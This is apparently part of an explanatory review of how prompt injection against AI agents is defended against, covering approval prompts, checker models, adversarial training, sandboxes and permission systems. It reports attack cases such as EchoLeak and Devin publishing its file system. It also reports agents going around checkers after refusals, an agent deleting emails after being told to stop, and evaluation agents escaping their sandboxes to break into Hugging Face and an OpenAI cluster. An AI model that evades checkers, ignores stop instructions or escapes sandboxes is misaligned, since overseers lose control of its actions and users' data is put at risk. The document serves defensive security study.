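If a command ran only when both the checker and the person allowed it, the two would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the checker alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the checker missed. If their errors were unrelated to the checker's, they should have caught about 16, or 13.6%. These commands were apparently harder for people too, which makes people less useful as a second check. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, though. If there were only a few, one or two could account for most of the checker's misses, and the six catches would be a poor guide to other commands.

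Letting the tired reviewer overrule the checker would be much worse. If the tester had made the final decision on every blocked command, and had answered as in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937. A person who is rarely asked, and who knows that a checker has objected, would probably look more closely, but the experiment did not test this. The question matters in practice because Claude sometimes asks the user for approval after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

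Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in agents so far, but fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If everyone had stayed at 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't make approval prompts a good defence.

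The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and published the result when it made that product the default. The testers had nothing at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees say they pay less attention when an agent runs in a controlled environment. The commands were also obviously dangerous. An attacker who plants instructions in a document would try to produce a request that looks like part of the task. Such a request would be harder for a person to spot, and possibly for the checker too, but the experiment did not test either of them on one.

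Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

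Anthropic included some of the 52 overstepping actions it collected earlier because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do stop dangerous actions. The checker would have let some of the 52 through. The six catches in the experiment may therefore understate how much an attentive owner adds. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure and advises users to review such changes themselves.

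### People who approve and people who are never asked

All 1,053 testers saw the dangerous command and could have refused it. Victims of EchoLeak and the later Copilot leaks would not have had that chance, because the data left without any approval prompt.

An approval prompt may fail to appear because the designers thought the step harmless. Claude Code, for instance, lets the agent read files without asking, and reading is how planted instructions reach the model. A prompt may also fail to appear because no software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only more text for the model to interpret, and no software blocked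 the deletions.

Users also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

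The proportions were reversed in Yan's own experiment, which tested people without software backgrounds. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action individually. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

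Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, and those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%. Participants who set their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group. Their rules decided little in advance, because they set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which returned the decision to them as a prompt. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran without a prompt under an "allow" rule.

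These participants still did far better than Anthropic's testers. They read plain-language descriptions and answered at most 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved unwanted actions, so refusing was routine. The unwanted actions arose because the assistant went beyond what it was asked to do, and no attacker was trying to disguise them. Even so, people who saw every action approved 40% of the unwanted ones.

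Adding approval prompts for actions that people are never asked about makes careless approval more likely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. This result is calculated, not observed in real reviewers, but the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

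### Which decisions people care about, and whether software can predict them

If users' attention is scarce, an agent should reserve its approval prompts for the decisions that matter to them. Of the respondents surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. Two-thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task, a judgement that could catch a planted instruction.

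Other preferences offer less protection. Nearly everyone (98.1%) is more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to prevent accidental deletions, but read-only tools can be enough to steal data. The refusal to share email is also hard to reconcile with the use of assistants such as Copilot, which are useful largely because they read email.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data they would let a future assistant share with various tools. Participants agreed to permanent sharing in 55.6% of cases involving entertainment, but only 22.2% of those involving finance. Many were strict about passports and children's names, but they also shared a good deal of data that the task didn't need. When they mistakenly thought a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, so a tool that requests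 too much data will often get it if the request sounds plausible.

The researchers then built a model to predict each person's decisions from their earlier answers and the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of decisions where its confidence was highest. Software might therefore answer some of the easy questions and leave the rest to the user.

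For a user with no history, accuracy was only 66.9%. About 69% of the decisions in the data were approvals, so a rule that approved everything would have scored slightly higher. A few answered questions raised accuracy to 77.7%. Even with a full history, the model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. The test included only decisions that people had marked as "always" or "never", and left out those where they wanted the assistant to ask again, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

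A system that learns from real approvals also can't easily tell a considered yes from a reflexive one. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Predicting preferences leaves much of the security problem unsolved. The model from Wu, Yang and colleagues bases its predictions on who the user is, what the user asked for, which tool is requesting the data and what kind of data it is. If the user normally lets the assistant send meeting details by email, a request to do so looks acceptable even when the recipient's address came from a stranger's message.

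## The case for better-trained models and automatic checkers

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to the weakness of approval prompts by training models to make the decisions users were supposed to make. They train the agent to ignore planted instructions and add a second model that checks the agent's actions before they happen.

The main advantage of using a model is that it can take context into account. Anthropic describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the automatic checker blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. A simple rule allowing the agent to assign roles would have let this through, and a rule forbidding it would also have blocked the read-only access the employee wanted. A more detailed rule could have allowed one and blocked the other,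 but somebody would have had to foresee the case. An agent that takes on any task a user can describe will keep running into cases nobody foresaw.

The same check can also block a dangerous action whatever the cause. Anthropic lists four possible causes: the agent is too eager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it, or it has a goal of its own. The checker also isn't subject to fatigue, as the study with 1,053 testers found. Developers can use each successful attack to train the next model.

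### Training models to rank instructions by source

Models learn in training to rank sources of instructions, and OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of attack on that ranking. In a "direct" injection, a user tries to override the system prompt, and in an "indirect" one, the instructions arrive in outside content. Zero-click attacks are indirect, so a model's score on direct injections is weak evidence of how well it resists them.

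Developers need a large supply of realistic attacks to train this ranking well. Human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can't write enough of them. Automating this is hard because an attacker may want almost anything that the user doesn't, even an answer in a different language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader can recognise success across all these goals. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

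OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a much larger version of this idea, an attacking model trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends its text, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward when an attack works, while the defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and completing the original task. If defenders didn't have to complete the task, they could score well by refusing to do anything with outside text. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new kinds of attack.

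In OpenAI's tests on scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, it found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

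OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and says the training left the model's general abilities intact. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model OpenAI had released by then, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as zero-click attacks do.

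### Results for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that training against GPT-Red continued to help. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell by about 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

A model that has trained against one attacker may simply have learned that attacker's habits, so tests with attacks from elsewhere are important. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with its safeguards on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had succeeded only 0.21% of the time, as in OpenAI's tests, the chance over 15 attempts would have been at most

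$$1 - (1 - 0.0021)^{15} \approx 3.1\%$$

Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have worked at least 0.6% of the time on average, nearly three times as often as OpenAI's. The gap may exist because Gray Swan selected strong attacks, but it suggests that OpenAI's internal figure underestimates how often other attackers would succeed. Even so, Astra improved a lot on both tests.

Anthropic's models do better still on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

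| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) |

The two companies' Gray Swan figures come from separate system cards and may be based on different selections of attacks, so the gap between Astra and Opus 5 is less certain than each company's improvement over its earlier model.

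Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can evidently get better at resisting a stranger's instructions while getting worse at refusing bad requests from its user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November, so the Claude results here are for earlier models.

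OpenAI also trains Astra to decide when to involve the user. A written confirmation policy specifies when the model should stop and ask, for instance before a purchase. In simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate was already 3.4% without the policy and fell only to 3.0% with it. Its rate of leaking data didn't fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Asking the user apparently helps a better-trained model less, at least on the mistakes in this test.

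### How auto mode checks an action

Even a well-trained agent sometimes follows a planted instruction, so Claude Code's auto mode adds checks around the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send a project's secret settings to an outside address for "validation".

The agent can read the file without asking, but a probe first scans the contents for signs of an attempt to take control of the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning that the text is suspect and that the agent should return to the user's request. The agent still gets the file, so a false alarm does little harm. But the warning is only more text for the model to interpret, and the probe can miss an attack, as Microsoft's screening classifier did with the EchoLeak email.

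Suppose the agent now tries to send the settings. Ordinary software first allows some actions without a further check, including the use of tools that only read or search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and undo later. It applies the user's own permission rules too, except for very broad ones such as allowing every Python command. Web requests, most other commands and the use of outside services go to the checker.

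The checker is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March 2026 version. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision. Software removes the agent's explanations first, so a hijacked or overeager agent can't argue that the action is safe. The software also removes everything the tools returned, so the attacker's text never reaches the checker directly. In the example, the checker doesn't see the file, but it can see that the user never asked to send secrets to an outside address.

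The checker did worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the full record. When it got only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the tool results from the checker has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user didn't name, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The missing results could also matter in an attack. Auto mode treats sending data to a service the user never mentioned as a risk, but a user might say "send the report to the contact in the file". The checker would then receive the user's request and an address that might fit it, but its input wouldn't show who wrote the address.

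The checker decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and go ahead. If an action is flagged, the checker looks at the same information again in the second stage and reasons about it before deciding.

Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules for what to block, written in ordinary language. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing other people's review. The checker applies these rules and then a short list of exceptions before considering what the user authorised. It is supposed to read permission narrowly, so "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a repair. Nobody has to write a new policy for each task, though organisations can change the rules and list the services they trust.

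When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running with no user present.

Until then, the arrangement partly depends on the agent accepting the refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, the similar checker in its coding agent Codex. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the checker in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured checker. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts, so training the agent better can also make the checker more effective.

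### Error rates and later changes

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on the 52 real actions that had gone further than an employee wanted and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
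| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts auto mode's false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also raises the number of attempted leaks that get through from 18 to 57 per 1,000. Anthropic could have chosen the stricter setting, but an agent that wrongly stops one harmless action in twelve would probably drive many users back to running it with no checks.

The 17% figure is also very uncertain. It comes from about nine misses in a sample of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions were also overeager ones that no attacker was trying to disguise.

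By August, Anthropic had created a category of actions that the checker is designed never to approve. It covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add other actions. Users who want to take these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March happened because the checker wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Consent no longer matters for exfiltration, but the checker can still misjudge whether an action is exfiltration.

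Auto mode also partly makes up for hiding tool results from the checker by giving it other information. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the system shows the checker what work is at risk.

### Tests by outside companies

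Some of these changes came out of a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the checker. Anthropic improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

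On these new attacks, the improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks is the more important result, because Anthropic could have fixed the misses it had seen without making the checker better in general. The losses also matter, because the checker had caught far more attacks than it missed. If its miss rate started at 12%, the improved checker would catch about six more attacks in every hundred and miss nearly two that it used to catch.

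Anthropic also commissioned a July 2026 test in which Trajectory Labs compared whole agents. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 indirect-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

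The result is impressive, but it provides very little evidence about auto mode itself, because Claude's training had already stopped nearly every attack and left auto mode almost nothing to catch. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same generation of Claude models. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if all three models faced the full set.

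The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a better guide to what a checker can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with the Auto-review checker. The checker therefore seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a large but partial benefit.

The comparison between the companies is less reliable. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used the same attacks on every agent. An attacker who tailored the attacks to each agent might succeed more often against any of them. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, so the test left out safeguards that the companies build into their browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and GPT-6 Astra has since replaced the model that was tested.

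Even with zero successes in 72 scenarios, an attack could still work in about 4% of similar scenarios, assuming the 72 are a fair sample. Repeating each scenario ten times reduces this uncertainty less than testing 720 different scenarios would, because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again.

### What a low failure rate promises

These tests measure how often a defence failed against a particular set of attacks. They don't guarantee that it will block the next attack, because attackers choose what to try and can repeat whatever works.

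The same model can also have very different failure rates in different settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. A company that had seen only the coding result would have had no warning of the failures in the graphical interface. Newer models do much better.

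A low failure rate can also mean many successful attacks when a product has many users. If an attacker emailed an instruction to 100,000 agents and each failed 0.21% of the time, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, about 210 would follow it. Real emails might work more or less often than GPT-Red's attacks.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers. The companies therefore combine several imperfect defences. An attack on Claude Code has to get past the probe, persuade the agent, and then produce an action that is accepted by the checker, which hasn't read the attacker's text.

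If each of the three layers would stop 90% of attacks on its own, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three, provided that attacks that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next. But an instruction that closely resembles the user's own request could get past all three because of that resemblance. The probe might detect nothing suspicious, the agent might treat the instruction as part of its task, and the checker might find that the resulting action fits the user's request.

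## The case for limiting what the agent is permitted to do

A planted instruction that gets past the probe, the agent and the checker still fails if the agent lacks the access to carry it out. Narrow permissions limit what an attacker could do if an attack on the model succeeds, and the case for them rests on the assumption that some attacks will.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is the main statement of this view. It supports training better models but argues that security must not depend on them alone. Attackers repeatedly evaded the defences developers built into image-recognition models, and the same has happened with language models. A model can also behave differently from one run to the next, or after a small change in its input. The paper raises the same objection to using a second model as the checker, because nobody can state precisely which actions it will block.

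When ordinary software enforces a written policy, people can see which rule blocked an action, and engineers can check the rules and the enforcing code against a specification. Removing a permission also never unblocks an action that the policy used to block. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, as the mixed results for Claude Opus 5.5 showed.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

The researchers reviewed eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agents Cursor and Devin, and recorded which security principles each violated. Most violated more than one principle.

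| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data reaches only the places the policy allows | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every action passes through a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the parts that enforce the policy | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 2 |

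The counts leave out a few violations that appear in the descriptions of the individual attacks. Including them would make the totals seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance.

The coding agent Devin had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. A malicious web page got Devin to use this tool to publish its whole file system. The researchers suggest limiting the tool to a safe range of ports (numbered connection points) and letting only someone outside the agent's sandbox change that range. Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without asking, so an attacker could have the agent grant itself new permissions. Making the file read-only for the agent would have prevented this.

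The counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is. The researchers classified the attacks after the fact, and used "secure information flow" broadly enough to cover accepting instructions from an unknown source. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one person, Johann Rehberger, whose blog the paper lists as an author affiliation. Even in this sample, the researchers did not blame excessive permissions for four of the attacks.

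### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

A sandbox can restrict an agent's code to chosen folders, and a filter on outgoing connections can restrict it to approved addresses. Neither depends on working out what the agent is trying to do. For Devin, the researchers recommend blocking connections to arbitrary servers and denying access to files containing passwords and keys unless the current task requires them.

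These controls suit coding agents better than email assistants. An operating system can check which file a program opens or which server it contacts, but not whether an email is going to the right person. A hijacked email assistant could do all its damage through the one mail service it needs to reach.

A sandbox can also fail if a service outside it acts on the agent's behalf. This happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026, when the company had switched off some of the models' safeguards. No outside attacker was directing the agents, which ran in separate sandboxes and could not connect directly to the internet. But they could download software packages through a shared service, which they used to communicate with each other and send requests to outside servers. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to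 one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The researchers say this sandbox did not apply the principles properly, because its check on direct connections did not cover requests sent through the package service. That is their reply to people who conclude from such incidents that a capable enough agent will escape any sandbox. It explains the failure, but it also shows how easily designers can miss an indirect route. Trusted Microsoft services gave attackers the same kind of route in EchoLeak and one of the later Copilot leaks. Defenders therefore have to find out what a destination will do on request before they approve it.

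### Credentials that expire with the task

Agents log in to other services with credentials such as keys and tokens. If an agent holds a key with all of its user's access, anyone who hijacks the agent has that access too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and the cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own identity. It also recommends credentials that cover only the resources and operations the task needs and expire when the task is done.

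The guidance describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies therefore want software to check authorisation at each request.

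Credential expiry does little against an attack during the task, because the credential is still valid. EchoLeak needed only the time it took Copilot to answer a question. Limiting what the credential covers helps more, and would have reduced the theft in SalesBleed.

Credentials also convey only roughly what the user wants. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deriving the agent's authority from the user's authenticated request. That authority is limited by purpose, resource, tool arguments, budget, expiry and how far the agent may delegate it, and the model cannot extend it through anything it writes.

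Li and colleagues also explain why vetting a tool before installation isn't enough. They describe an email add-on whose code sends whatever text the model gives it, and whose written instructions tell the model what to put in the email. A safe version and a malicious one can have identical code, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. However, software can inspect the email's contents and recipient just before it goes out.

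Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Success on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points. But PACE's full security guarantee applies to a strict version. All the experiments used a looser version, which can allow a call that one of its two checks has blocked.

### Rules for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an email's recipient. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. Since each task needs different permissions, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works.

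In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read mail, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the agent has the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

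An attacker could try to influence the model that writes the policy, so Progent treats changes that remove permissions differently from changes that add them. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The new policy may not allow any call that the old one blocked unless a person or a setting approves the change. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks for newly allowed calls across every possible argument. An attacker who fools the policy-writing model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

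Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent with a different model and also found a large reduction in attack success.

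In the test that produced the 1.0% rate, Progent approved every proposed policy change automatically, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The result therefore doesn't measure the guarantee against added permissions. It mainly shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies even after reading the attacker's text. With only the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any outside text, the rate was 2.5%. An attacker who controls only outside content can't influence that policy, so most of the protection came from the part of Progent that is hardest to manipulate.

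Refusing all added permissions produced a slightly lower attack success rate than approving them all, but it would have stopped the agent in the Alice example from posting the summary. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes added permissions, so the reviewer would see few requests. But an attacker who needs a new permission has to get one of those requests approved, and the studies of approval prompts give little reason to expect an ordinary user to refuse it.

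Rules on arguments make a difference. A simpler defence in the same test, which removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need, let more attacks through and prevented more legitimate work, because it could only block a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions so closely resembled those of legitimate tools that, according to Shi and colleagues, people would struggle to tell them apart. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write by hand. Progent also checks only tool calls, not the text of the agent's answers. A similar check on Copilot would therefore have missed the image address that carried the data out in EchoLeak.

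### Permissions checked before the code runs

Some agents write short programs instead of making one tool call at a time. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which a compiler for the programming language Scala 3 checks the permissions in these programs before they run. To access a file or the network, a program needs a capability, which is a value that carries the right to use that particular resource. The agent's code can't create capabilities for itself. Each function's type, which describes what the function takes in and returns, also records which capabilities it can use. If the agent's code uses a capability it hasn't received, the compiler rejects the program and none of it runs.

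TACIT can also let an agent work with data it isn't allowed to see. In one example, an agent has to compare classified contracts and summarise the changes. The contracts arrive in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if that function uses no capabilities, so the function can't write to a file or send anything over the network. The result goes back into a sealed container, which only someone with the right clearance can open.

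The compiler can also limit a permission to one part of a program. If the agent receives access to a folder for one block of code, the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access for later.

Unlike a benchmark result, the compiler's check covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has tried. It still depends on the compiler, the supporting library and the system that runs the code. In the contracts example, the compiler can verify that the second model, which summarises the sealed text, receives no capabilities, but not whether it retains the text afterwards. Developers also have to build a suitable set of tools and permissions for each kind of agent. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

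### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for designers, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule covers deletions and payments as well as data theft. An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision.

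A sales agent like the one in SalesBleed reads public web forms, queries customer records and displays links in its answers. Because links can carry data out, the agent has all three properties, and its designer could remove any one of them.

| Property dropped | Change to the agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only records written by staff or other trusted people | Someone else has to process new enquiries |
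| B | It sees one enquiry and no other customer records | It can't look up the sender's earlier orders |
| C | It answers in plain text and can't edit records or send messages | Employees have to find links and update records themselves |

Dropping A defeats the purpose of an agent bought to handle enquiries. It is also difficult, because text from the form stays in the database and employees may copy it into other records. For a coding agent, Meta suggests filtering data by author. Doing the same here would require the sales database to record who wrote each piece of text.

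An agent that only sorts enquiries and passes them to the right salesperson loses little without B. If employees want answers based on a customer's history, limiting C is probably the better choice. This might not require removing every link. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones the agent constructed itself. A sales agent could still link to an existing product page, but couldn't add customer data to the address. This is stricter than approving whole domains, as Salesforce did, because a new address on an approved domain can still carry data. The restriction would also have to cover images and domain name lookups.

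An agent can keep all three properties if a person approves its actions, but Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also says its rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

An agent's permissions can sometimes change during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its internet connection before opening internal files. Any malicious instruction it picked up from the web would still be in its context and could distort its answer, but the agent could no longer send the files to the attacker.

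### Official guidance

On 1 May, the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance in which government agencies largely support narrow permissions. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out giving Copilot access to everything an employee can read. The agencies want system designers, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. But they also recommend injection filters and training against attacks, so they don't expect permissions to be enough.

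David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning privileged programs that can be tricked into acting for someone with fewer rights, as Copilot was in EchoLeak. He doubts that a complete fix is possible, so he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

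A simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have kept Copilot from answering any question that needed both a stranger's email and an internal document.

The joint guidance recommends the zero trust architecture published by NIST, the US standards agency, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the organisation's network. It also refers readers to lists of AI risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. Narisetty and colleagues cite an OWASP warning that an injection can compromise the very model used to detect injections. The official guidance overlaps with industry advice in an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which includes sandboxing and least privilege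 among the controls available to companies that deploy agents.

### Where data goes after the agent reads it

The main objection to relying on permissions is that they only allow or deny access. An agent may be permitted to read a file and to send an email, but neither permission determines whether it may put the file's contents in the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this limit and describes access control as a "gate". Odersky and colleagues raise the same problem with lists of allowed commands, since an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another.

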